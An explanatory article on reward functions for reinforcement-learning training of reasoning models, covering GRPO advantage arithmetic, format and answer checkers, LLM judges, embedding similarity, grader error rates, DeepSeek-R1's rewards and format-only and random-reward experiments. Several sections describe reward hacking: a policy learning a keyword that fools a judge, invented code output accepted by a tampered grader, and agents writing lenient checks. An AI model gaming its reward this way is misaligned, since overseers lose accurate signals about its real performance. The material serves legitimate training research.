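# Reward functions for training reasoning models: format checks, answer matching, LLM judges and embedding similarity

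## How a reward function trains a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers usually start with a model that already produces fluent text and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a grader (any program or model that turns a response into a score) scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward function combines the scores of one or more graders into a single number for training. That number doesn't indicate how to solve the question, so training reinforces any behavior that raises it, including behavior the designer didn't intend.

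*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the usual name for this practice, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), in which a checking function replaces a learned model of human preferences. Earlier that year, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most people now pair with RLVR, largely because DeepSeek-R1 did. Neither paper combined RLVR with GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* trained with PPO, an older algorithm that needs an extra network to predict rewards.

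### One question through the loop

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 as an example of its training questions. The answer is 79.637.

The policy, the language model being trained, receives the question and writes four complete responses, called rollouts. They differ because the policy draws each token (a word or part of one) at random from its own probabilities. Suppose one rollout does the subtraction, then the addition, and ends with 79.637. Two others make arithmetic mistakes. The fourth writes a few lines of Python, makes up their output and ends with −33.054. The fourth rollout's failure comes from a real run in which Egashira and colleagues had tampered with the grader.

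A simple grader compares each final number with a stored reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. GRPO turns them into advantages:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The correct rollout therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Roitman (2026) also divides by the group size when defining the standard deviation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Software that divides by the group size minus one gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and results of +1.5 and −0.5, which changes little.

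Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in the correct rollout and lowers the probability of each token in the other three. GRPO limits these changes in two ways. First, the training objective stops improving once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its old value in a single round, typically about 20%. Second, a KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of the model. Some developers leave out the KL penalty, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does to encourage exploration. The updated policy then generates new rollouts and the process repeats. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question, while Egashira and colleagues sampled four per question, for 64 questions at a time.

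*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, so the score contains no information about which step went wrong. If a rollout subtracts correctly and then adds incorrectly, training lowers the probability of both steps. The scheme presumably works because, over many groups, sound steps appear more often in accepted rollouts than in rejected ones.

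With rewards of 0 and 1, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether the grader accepts it and on the share p of rollouts accepted. An accepted rollout gets √((1−p)/p) and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)). If the grader accepts three rollouts in four, each accepted rollout gets +0.58. If it accepts one in four, that rollout gets +1.73, and if it accepts one in 64, that rollout gets about +7.9. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, even when the grader has accepted a rollout by mistake.

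If all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a group gives no gradient except through the KL penalty, and the computing time spent on it is wasted. This is common on hard questions. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, about 81% of groups of four contain no correct rollout, compared with about 4% of groups of 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO used by Egashira and colleagues and in *Reasoning Curriculum*, keeps only groups with at least one accepted and one rejected rollout. Roitman recommends choosing questions that the current policy solves between 20% and 80% of the time and repeating the selection as the policy improves.

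Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the size of a reward doesn't matter within a group. *Tulu 3* gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer, but GRPO would compute the same advantages from 10 as from 1. The same applies to a half-point bonus for putting the final answer in a box. If all four answers in a group are wrong and one of them has the box, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. A bonus meant to be minor therefore affects training at full strength whenever nothing else in the group varies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, notes that one variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division.

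### Four kinds of grader

The sample inputs and outputs below are invented for illustration.

| Grader | Sample input | Output | What it needs | Cost per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | A reasoning block, then an answer block containing "12" | 1 | A template | Close to nothing |
| Answer checker | Final answer "79.637"; reference answer "79.637" | 1 | A reference answer | Usually close to nothing |
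| LLM judge | The question, the reference answer "79.637", and a response ending "seventy-nine point six three seven" | "Yes", which counts as 1 | A judge model, usually with a reference answer or a list of criteria | One run of the judge |
| Embedding similarity | Reference "Air scatters blue light most"; response "Blue light scatters more than red in air" | 0.96 | An encoder model and a reference text | One pass through the encoder |

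A format check tests the shape of a response and ignores its content, so an answer of "12" passes whether or not it is correct. Roitman gives an example, a few lines of code that return a reward of 1 if the whole response consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block, and 0 otherwise. The check is useful because it trains the model to put the final answer where another program can find it.

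An answer checker extracts the answer from the response and compares it with the reference, and either step can fail. For a set of grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the reference. Roitman's example requires identical strings, so it would reject "79.6370" if the reference is "79.637". More careful checkers first convert both answers to a common notation, or use algebra software to test whether they are equal. For programming tasks, the checker runs the policy's code against unit tests.

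An LLM judge is a language model that receives the response, normally with the reference answer, and returns a verdict. It can handle phrasings that nobody wrote a rule for, but each verdict requires running a model. Egashira and colleagues used 256 rollouts per step, so judging every rollout would add 256 runs to each step. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports how much training time increased in two setups where a rule did part of the grading. A small judge of 1.5 billion parameters, called only after a rule had rejected a response, lengthened each training step by 6%. Another combination of rule and model lengthened training by 25.7%. Running a state-of-the-art judge on every rollout is far more expensive, and Egashira and colleagues give that expense as a reason why developers settle for weaker graders.

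Embedding similarity suits answers that are sentences. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector. It encodes the response and the reference text, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real encoders produce vectors of hundreds of numbers or more. An encoder processes each text in one pass, so it should usually take less compute than a judge that generates its verdict word by word, and the reference vector needs computing only once.

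Unlike a yes-or-no grader, cosine similarity almost never gives a whole group equal scores. This sometimes helps, but in a group with similarities of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, GRPO's division again produces advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. A difference of 0.01, which may reflect only word choice, then trains the policy as strongly as the difference between a right sum and a wrong one.

### When the grader is wrong

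Suppose the policy writes 100 rollouts and a careful person works out which of them are correct. The grader's decisions might fall like this:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong response | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The six wrong responses that the grader accepts are false positives. With 60 wrong responses in total, the false positive rate is 10%. The ten correct responses that it rejects are false negatives, and with 40 correct responses in total, the false negative rate is 25%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, 30 out of 36, or 83%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, 30 out of 40, or 75%.

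Precision depends on the policy as well as on the grader. Suppose the same grader scores harder questions, on which only 100 of 1,000 rollouts are correct. At unchanged error rates it accepts 75 correct responses and 90 wrong ones, so precision drops to 45% and training reinforces more wrong responses than correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers for mathematics have precision of at least 0.99 and average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. On general-science questions, the checkers' recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58.

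In the group of four, a false negative on the only correct rollout leaves all four at 0, so training does not reinforce the correct solution. If two rollouts are correct and the grader rejects one of them, the rejected one gets −0.58 and training discourages sound arithmetic. A false positive reinforces a wrong solution. If the grader accepts the rollout with the invented Python output when the other three are also wrong, that rollout gets +1.73, the same as a correct solution would have received.

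How much grading errors harm training over thousands of steps depends on what the errors have in common. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if the chance of misgrading a response depends only on whether the response is correct. Flipping a random 10% of all verdicts would be an example. No word or habit distinguishes the wrong answers that are marked correct from those that aren't, so the policy cannot learn to produce the rewarded ones. Random errors mostly weaken the signal and slow learning, although Gupta and Joshi add that they can also lower final accuracy under a fixed training budget.

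A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the response. A checker that rejects correct answers in one notation makes systematic false negatives, which the policy can often avoid by changing its notation. A judge that accepts any response containing a certain keyword makes systematic false positives, so the policy could gain reward for wrong answers by including the keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Many systematic errors are not exploitable. For example, the policy can't learn anything useful for other questions from a wrong reference answer to a single question, and training can't reinforce a keyword that the policy never writes.

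In the keyword case, one of four rollouts is correct, one is wrong but contains the keyword, and two are wrong without it. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and their advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Writing the keyword gets the same advantage as getting the sum right, and it is much easier to learn. Some steps later, all four rollouts contain the keyword. Their rewards are all 1, so their advantages and the gradient are zero, even though the policy may still solve only one sum in four.

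At that point the average training reward is a perfect 1.0, while the true reward, the score a faultless grader would give, is 0.25. This is reward hacking, in which the model raises its training reward by exploiting the grader while the true reward stalls or falls. The two rewards can also differ without hacking. In the table of 100 rollouts, the training reward is 0.36 and the true reward is 0.40, although the model has not exploited the grader.

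A developer who watches only the training reward cannot tell hacking from progress. Developers usually lack a perfect grader to compare against, because if they had one that was practical to run, they would train with it. Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by using sums, which can be checked exactly, and deliberately making the checker faulty. For tasks without an exact checker, researchers have to estimate the true reward with a stronger model or human labels. What counts as correct also depends on the designer's goal. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. They also found that nearly all published error rates for graders come from fixed sets of responses, whereas a policy's responses keep changing during training, partly in reaction to the grader.

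## DeepSeek-R1: rewards for correct answers and for format

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 reasoning models mostly on questions that a program can grade in much the same way as a sum. A program can grade a sum almost perfectly because it has one exact answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described the method in January 2025. The journal *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement.

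The paper covers two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with rewards from two simple rules. R1 went through several more training stages, with more reward terms, to make its output readable and useful for ordinary requests. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, credits R1's success with making rule-based rewards popular. These rewards soon spread beyond mathematics. The survey describes Visual-RFT, in which a model marks objects in images and is scored by how much the marked area overlaps the true one.

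### Two rules, added together

DeepSeek started R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. Developers would normally fine-tune such a model on worked solutions first, but Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

Every training question went into the same short template, which describes a conversation where an assistant first thinks about the problem and then answers. The reasoning goes between "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags. DeepSeek left out any advice on how to reason so that it could observe what the model developed by itself.

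The first rule is the accuracy reward. For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, according to the supplement. For code, a compiler checks the answer against a set of test cases. The science questions are all multiple choice, so a program only needs to compare the chosen option with the correct one.

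The second rule is the format reward, which the model earns by putting its reasoning between the think tags. The total is a plain sum:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

Guo and colleagues state that the two terms have the same weight, though their introduction leaves out the format term and says the reward depends only on correct final answers. They don't give the format reward's values. If that reward is also 1 or 0, a rollout can score 2, 1 or 0, and a correct answer without the tags scores the same as a wrong answer with them.

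If a group of four rollouts has one correct with tags, one correct without tags, one wrong with tags and one wrong without, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO's advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training therefore neither reinforces nor discourages the correct solution that lacks the tags. This can only matter early on, because once the policy always writes the tags, the format reward adds 1 to every rollout and cancels, so only accuracy distinguishes them. Other developers make the format a condition for earning the accuracy reward, instead of adding the two.

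DeepSeek used no neural reward model here, either to score outcomes or to score individual steps. A neural reward model is a network that has learned to predict how good a response is. Guo and colleagues avoided such models because they had seen policies learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take a lot of computing power and complicate the pipeline.

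Running code against tests takes no GPU memory, but it takes time, so DeepSeek's engineers ran the rule-based graders in parallel with other work to hide the delay. For software engineering tasks, the delay was so long that DeepSeek hardly used reinforcement learning on them. Guo and colleagues give this as the reason R1 improved so little over DeepSeek-V3 in that area.

### What the two rules produced

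R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 512 rollouts (16 for each of 32 questions), or about 5.3 million over the full run. The KL coefficient was 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty only limited how far the policy moved since the last replacement.

The paper's figures for the size of R1-Zero's training set are hard to reconcile. Training ran for 10,400 steps at 32 questions a step, or 332,800 questions in total. Guo and colleagues equate this with 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. But the supplement lists only about 88,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Perhaps R1-Zero trained on a larger set than the one listed.

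The main result is R1-Zero's improvement on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

These gains are good evidence that the policy didn't just learn to fool its checker. AIME answers are plain numbers, so a checker has little room to accept a wrong one. DeepSeek took its mathematical training questions only from competitions held before 2023. It also removed passages from its training text that shared long word sequences with test questions, though it admits this filter misses paraphrases.

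The responses also grew much longer. Neither rule rewards length or self-correction, so the policy must have learned to write more because longer attempts were right more often. DeepSeek counted words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became frequent after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, the company doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The higher limit may therefore partly explain the spread of "wait".

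The reward may explain only part of this result. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues conclude that the pre-trained model already had the potential to reason, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power brought it out. With a weaker starting model, the same two rules might have very little to reinforce.

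### The extra rewards in R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. To build R1, DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, and saved a checkpoint after each step. The scores below come from Guo and colleagues. A Codeforces rating measures success in programming contests. In ArenaHard, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's answers.

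| Checkpoint | Step just completed | Rewards in that step | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | Accuracy, format | 77.9 | 1444 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | None | 59.0 | 1534 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | First round of reinforcement learning | Accuracy, format, language consistency | 74.0 | 1687 | 73.2 |
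| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | None | 78.1 | 1746 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Second round of reinforcement learning | The same, plus preference models near the end | 79.8 | 2029 | 92.3 |

The final model, R1, scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while R1-Zero scored 75.8%. The gap was larger on the 2024 Chinese national mathematics olympiad, where R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. So the training that made R1 more readable also made it less accurate on some hard questions.

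**Language consistency.** In the first round DeepSeek added a third term to the reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 190 of 200 words are in the target language, the language term is 0.95. DeepSeek added it directly to the other rewards. It has little influence in a group with both right and wrong answers, because a correct, tagged rollout with 90% consistency gets 2.9, while a wrong one with perfect consistency gets 2.0. When the policy gets every answer to a question right, or every answer wrong, only the language term varies, so the question trains only language consistency. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a difference of 0.02 can then produce advantages as large as those from a difference in correctness.

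DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on the same kind of data, in two runs of about 5,000 steps. Language consistency slowly declined without the reward and remained stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, but scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, were slightly lower with the reward. The company kept it because people prefer text in one language. That is a reasonable choice, but the evidence for how much it reduces programming performance is one pair of runs on a model far smaller than R1.

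**Helpfulness and safety.** No rule can decide whether a poem or a piece of advice is good, so for such requests DeepSeek used learned reward models, which it had avoided for reasoning. To train the helpfulness model, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare two responses to the same request. They ran each comparison four times with the order shuffled, since a judge may favor whichever response comes first, and kept a pair only if the averaged scores differed by more than 1. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. This left 66,000 pairs. They trained a second model on 106,000 labeled examples to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

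The helpfulness model sees only the final summary that follows the reasoning, so that its preferences interfere less with how the policy thinks. The safety model sees everything. In the second round the full formula was:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward is the sum of the rewards from R1-Zero's two rules. The general reward is the score from one of the two learned models plus a format reward. Presumably a mathematics question receives only the reasoning reward, and a request for a poem receives only the general reward.

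The second round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general requests and preference models only in the last 400. DeepSeek's stated reason is that more steps with the preference models may lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, gives a different but compatible explanation, that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

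Those 400 steps probably account for much of the rise on ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, since the earlier rounds with rules alone had not improved that score. DeepSeek produced the preference pairs with ArenaHard's own prompt format, in which a language model writes its own answer, compares two others with it and picks the better one. The benchmark then used a different model to make the same kind of judgment. R1's answers certainly got better by the standards of language models that judge in this way, but it is less clear how much better people would find them.

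### The reward hacking that DeepSeek documented

The supplement covers the hacking in a short passage and one graph, which shows a training run of about 700 steps with the helpfulness model as grader. The reward rises (on an axis from 3 to 5) while the share of Codeforces problems that the policy solves falls (on an axis from 0.28 to 0.36). DeepSeek's explanation is that the policy can exploit systematic biases in the reward model.

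The graph doesn't prove that learned graders invite hacking, though it is often taken as proof. It plots programming performance, whereas a true reward for helpfulness would measure whether people liked the responses. A policy that spends 700 steps learning to write pleasant summaries could lose some skill at programming contests without exploiting any flaw in the grader, because nothing in that training rewards working code. To distinguish this from reward hacking, DeepSeek would have needed human ratings of the responses, or at least some examples of bad responses that the grader rated highly. It shows neither, and it doesn't identify the bias that the policy supposedly exploited.

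Under either explanation, it is useful to track a measure separate from the training reward. Without one, the developers would not have noticed that something they cared about was getting worse while the reward kept rising. They limited the damage by stopping after 400 steps. The finished model's Codeforces rating was 2029, up from 1746 before the second round, so the short period of preference training didn't cancel the gains from the rule-based rewards.

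### How far rules resist hacking

Guo and colleagues conclude that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and that they got a reliable reward by using rules. The first conclusion makes sense because a learned grader gives some score to every possible text, including kinds of text that were absent from its training data, and millions of rollouts are an efficient search for texts that it overrates. A program that compares two numbers can't be exploited this way, because confident tone, flattery and elegant layout don't affect its result.

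DeepSeek's rules could still reward bad work. The science questions have four to eight options, so a random guess is correct 12.5% to 25% of the time, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer reached by sound reasoning. A policy could also earn the format reward by writing one meaningless phrase between the think tags. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, warns that rule-based rewards can themselves encourage reward hacking, although researchers adopted them to avoid it.

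Code tests are the most obvious weak point, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. For part of its fine-tuning data, DeepSeek collected problems from two programming contest sites, 5,151 from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The official tests are not public, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that known incorrect solutions failed. This removes many false negatives and false positives, but a wrong program could still pass if no earlier contestant had made the same mistake.

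DeepSeek also chose its questions to suit its rules. It left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness is difficult to determine, and it used real-world logic puzzles in multiple-choice form so that a program could grade them. R1's reward is therefore reliable partly because of the questions DeepSeek chose, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this reliability doesn't carry over to writing.

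DeepSeek did use a language model to judge reasoning at one stage, when it selected examples for the second round of fine-tuning. Rules could not check the answers to some of the questions, so DeepSeek-V3 received the question, the reference answer and the response, and had to write an analysis before labeling the response correct or incorrect. A mistaken label adds one bad example to the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples, but the policy can't learn to exploit the judge's errors because it isn't trained against the judge over thousands of steps.

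### DeepSeek's graders after R1

DeepSeek used learned graders before R1 and relied on them more afterwards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using DeepSeek-V3 to judge answers to open-ended questions, including its own answers. The model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two responses, and 89.6 when its judgment was decided by a vote over six verdicts. In the next two major reports, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek keeps rules for tasks that rules can grade and replaces the preference models used for other tasks.

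| Model | Task | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | Mathematics, science, logic | Match with the reference answer |
| | Code | Compiler and tests |
| | General requests | Learned preference models and a format reward |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | Repairing real software | Test suites |
| | Planning and similar tasks with tools | A Python function written for each task |
| | Some search requests | A language model scoring against a rubric |
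| V3.2-Speciale (December 2025) | Proofs | The reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2 |
| V4 (2026) | Tasks that are easy to verify | Rules or tests |
| | Tasks that are hard to verify | The policy itself, scoring against a rubric |

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response. The language model that applies the rubric, which DeepSeek calls a generative reward model, writes out its assessment before giving a score.

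R1's training excluded proofs, but DeepSeek included them when it trained V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant trained only on reasoning. DeepSeek took the reward for this variant from its earlier project DeepSeekMath-V2, which trains a model to verify proofs. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) credits that project with "meta-verification", a check on the verifier's assessments that makes them more faithful.

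V3.2 also applied rule-based rewards to more tasks by having a language model write the rules. One generated task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan is laborious to find but can be checked with a few lines of code. An AI agent writes the task, a solution and a verification function together. If the solution fails verification, the agent changes the solution or the function until the solution passes. Passing is only weak evidence that the function is correct, because the agent may have made it too lenient. DeepSeek then discards any task that its model never solves in 100 attempts, which removes impossible tasks but not those with lenient verification functions.

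The safeguard is stronger for software repair, because the tests are checked against a known fix that a person wrote independently. DeepSeek accepts a test environment only if that fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none that passed before.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also computes the advantage differently, as the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 therefore give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 instead of +1.73 and −0.58. A difference of 0.02 in a minor term gives an advantage of at most 0.02, even when every answer in the group is correct. If R1 had used this version, small differences in its language reward would not have produced large advantages in all-correct groups.

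V4 went furthest in replacing the old graders. DeepSeek dropped the preference models that output only a number and made the policy its own judge on tasks that are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its answers, and DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. This resolves one objection from the R1 paper, since the grader no longer falls behind the policy or needs separate retraining, but not the other, since a model that believes something false will probably also accept it when grading. DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust but gives no error rate.

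V4 also avoids adding up rewards from different fields. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reward signals, including length penalties that depend on how long the model is supposed to think. It then trains one final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists on the final model's own responses. This last stage uses no reward function, whereas R1 needed a single formula to cover mathematics, poems and safety in the same batch.

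## Training on format alone

DeepSeek added its format reward to an accuracy reward, so a well-formatted wrong answer could earn only part of the total. Other researchers have since removed the accuracy reward to see what a policy learns from format alone. In some of these experiments, mathematics scores rose nearly as much as they did when training used reference answers, but in one they fell almost to zero.

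These results are less contradictory than they look because GRPO reinforces whole rollouts, so a format reward also reinforces whatever tends to accompany the format in the policy's rollouts. For example, if the policy boxes 90% of its correct answers but only 50% of its wrong ones, rewarding the box favors correct answers. The same reward reinforces guessing if the box mostly comes with hurried guesses.

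### Format and length in place of answers

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained several models without reference answers. The main one was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Their format check looks for a boxed answer and uses SymPy, an algebra program, to test whether the box contains valid mathematics. A box with 3/2 or x² + 12y = 1 passes, while an empty box or "x +* 2" fails. The check doesn't test whether the answer is correct, so a model that boxed "7" for every question would always pass.

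For about 15 steps, the format-only reward worked as well as the answer-matching reward, and those steps produced roughly 85% of the total improvement. After 100 steps, the format-only run had barely improved further.

A separate test by Xin and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, suggests why. The untrained model put its answer in a valid box 87.3% of the time and was right 61.7% of the time. Format training raised these figures to 96.3% and 70.1%. If every malformed answer counts as wrong, accuracy among well-formed answers rose only from 71% to 73%. Training on correct answers raised it to 78%. So the format reward may mostly have taught the model to finish with an answer that the evaluator could read, which is useful but soon stops producing gains.

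The gradient also shrinks as more rollouts pass, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which all of them pass. Xin and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per question. If each has a 96.3% chance of passing, independently of the others, all eight pass in about 74% of groups, compared with 34% at the start.

Xin and colleagues therefore added a reward for length. With x as the response's length divided by the maximum, and p as the preferred fraction, the formula is:

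length reward = 1 − (1 − x/p)² when x is at most p

length reward = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² when x is greater than p

They set p to 0.5. A response that uses a quarter of the available length gets 0.75, one that uses half gets 1, one that uses three quarters gets 0.5, and one that uses all of it gets −1. A valid box adds 1 to this score, and without one the total can't exceed 0. A response with a valid box that uses half the available length therefore gets the highest possible total, 2, even if its answer is wrong.

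Response length still varies after nearly every rollout has a box, so the policy continues to receive a signal. Responses shortened during the first 30 steps and later grew by an average of 14%. The penalty for very long responses matters. When Xin and colleagues combined a correctness reward with one that simply rose with length, 52.9% of responses were cut off at the length limit by step 54.

The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another competition set.

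| Starting model | Before training | Answer matching | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

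Training on format alone achieved 91% of the gain from answer matching on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the leveling off made little difference there. It achieved 59% on the Llama model and 44% on the Mathstral model. DeepSeekMath's starting score of 0.3 is so low that the evaluator probably couldn't parse most of its answers, which would leave a lot for a format reward to fix.

The paper's best-known result is 40.0% on AIME 2024, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored after training on 7,500 MATH questions with the format and length rewards. Answer matching gave 26.7%. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and each model had one attempt at each, so the difference is 12 correct answers against 8. Training on a different question set gave 10 correct answers, and a slightly different length formula gave 8. These results suggest that the two rewards can match the performance of answer matching on this model, but don't show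 that they beat it.

### Even random rewards raised scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a reward with no connection to the response can still improve a model, which is evidence against the idea that format rewards work because good answers tend to have good form. (The lead author is Rulin Shao, not the Zhihong Shao of *DeepSeekMath*.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty, and changed only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

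| Reward | A response gets 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | It matches a wrong answer that the untrained model favored | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains a box that isn't empty | 13.8 |

The format reward did worst. The policy scored 71.4% at step 150, a gain of 22 points, but had lost about 8 of those points by step 300.

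Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to what they call code reasoning. In 65% of its responses, the untrained model wrote Python and then made up the program's output, because it couldn't run code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses in words alone. Every reward in the table made code reasoning more common, some quickly and some gradually, and with the weak and spurious rewards it reached about 90% or more of responses. In the format run, the policy switched from words to code on 152 test questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.7% to 78.3%.

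Two further experiments support a causal link between using Python and scoring higher. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. When the format reward also required the response to contain no Python, the gains from training disappeared. The second result is harder to interpret because the added condition also trains the model to stop using code, which helps it score higher. Losing that help could have canceled a real gain from readable answers.

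The results on other models were mostly flat or negative. OLMo2-7B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with ground-truth rewards. Llama models gained little from spurious rewards, and some got worse. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. The format reward lowered its accuracy. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, its accuracy rose 8.9 points. The same restriction removed the gains in a model that was more accurate with code.

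### The dispute over the cause

Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward result to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can change in one round. They proposed this as a hypothesis in June 2025 and made it central to their February 2026 revision.

A random reward gives a rollout a positive or negative advantage regardless of its content. The average advantage over many rollouts is zero, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel. With clipping, a probability that has risen past the upper limit gets no more upward pushes, but rollouts with negative advantages still push it down. Below the lower limit, it gets only upward pushes. With the usual limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. If it starts at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, but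 it still gets pushed back up if it falls below 0.72. On balance, clipping favors what the policy already tends to write, such as Python in the case of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping in three ways, random rewards gave no reliable improvement and code didn't become more common. The unclipped runs were erratic, however, and some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also treats clipping under random rewards as mainly changing how varied the policy's output is, without supplying useful information about answers.

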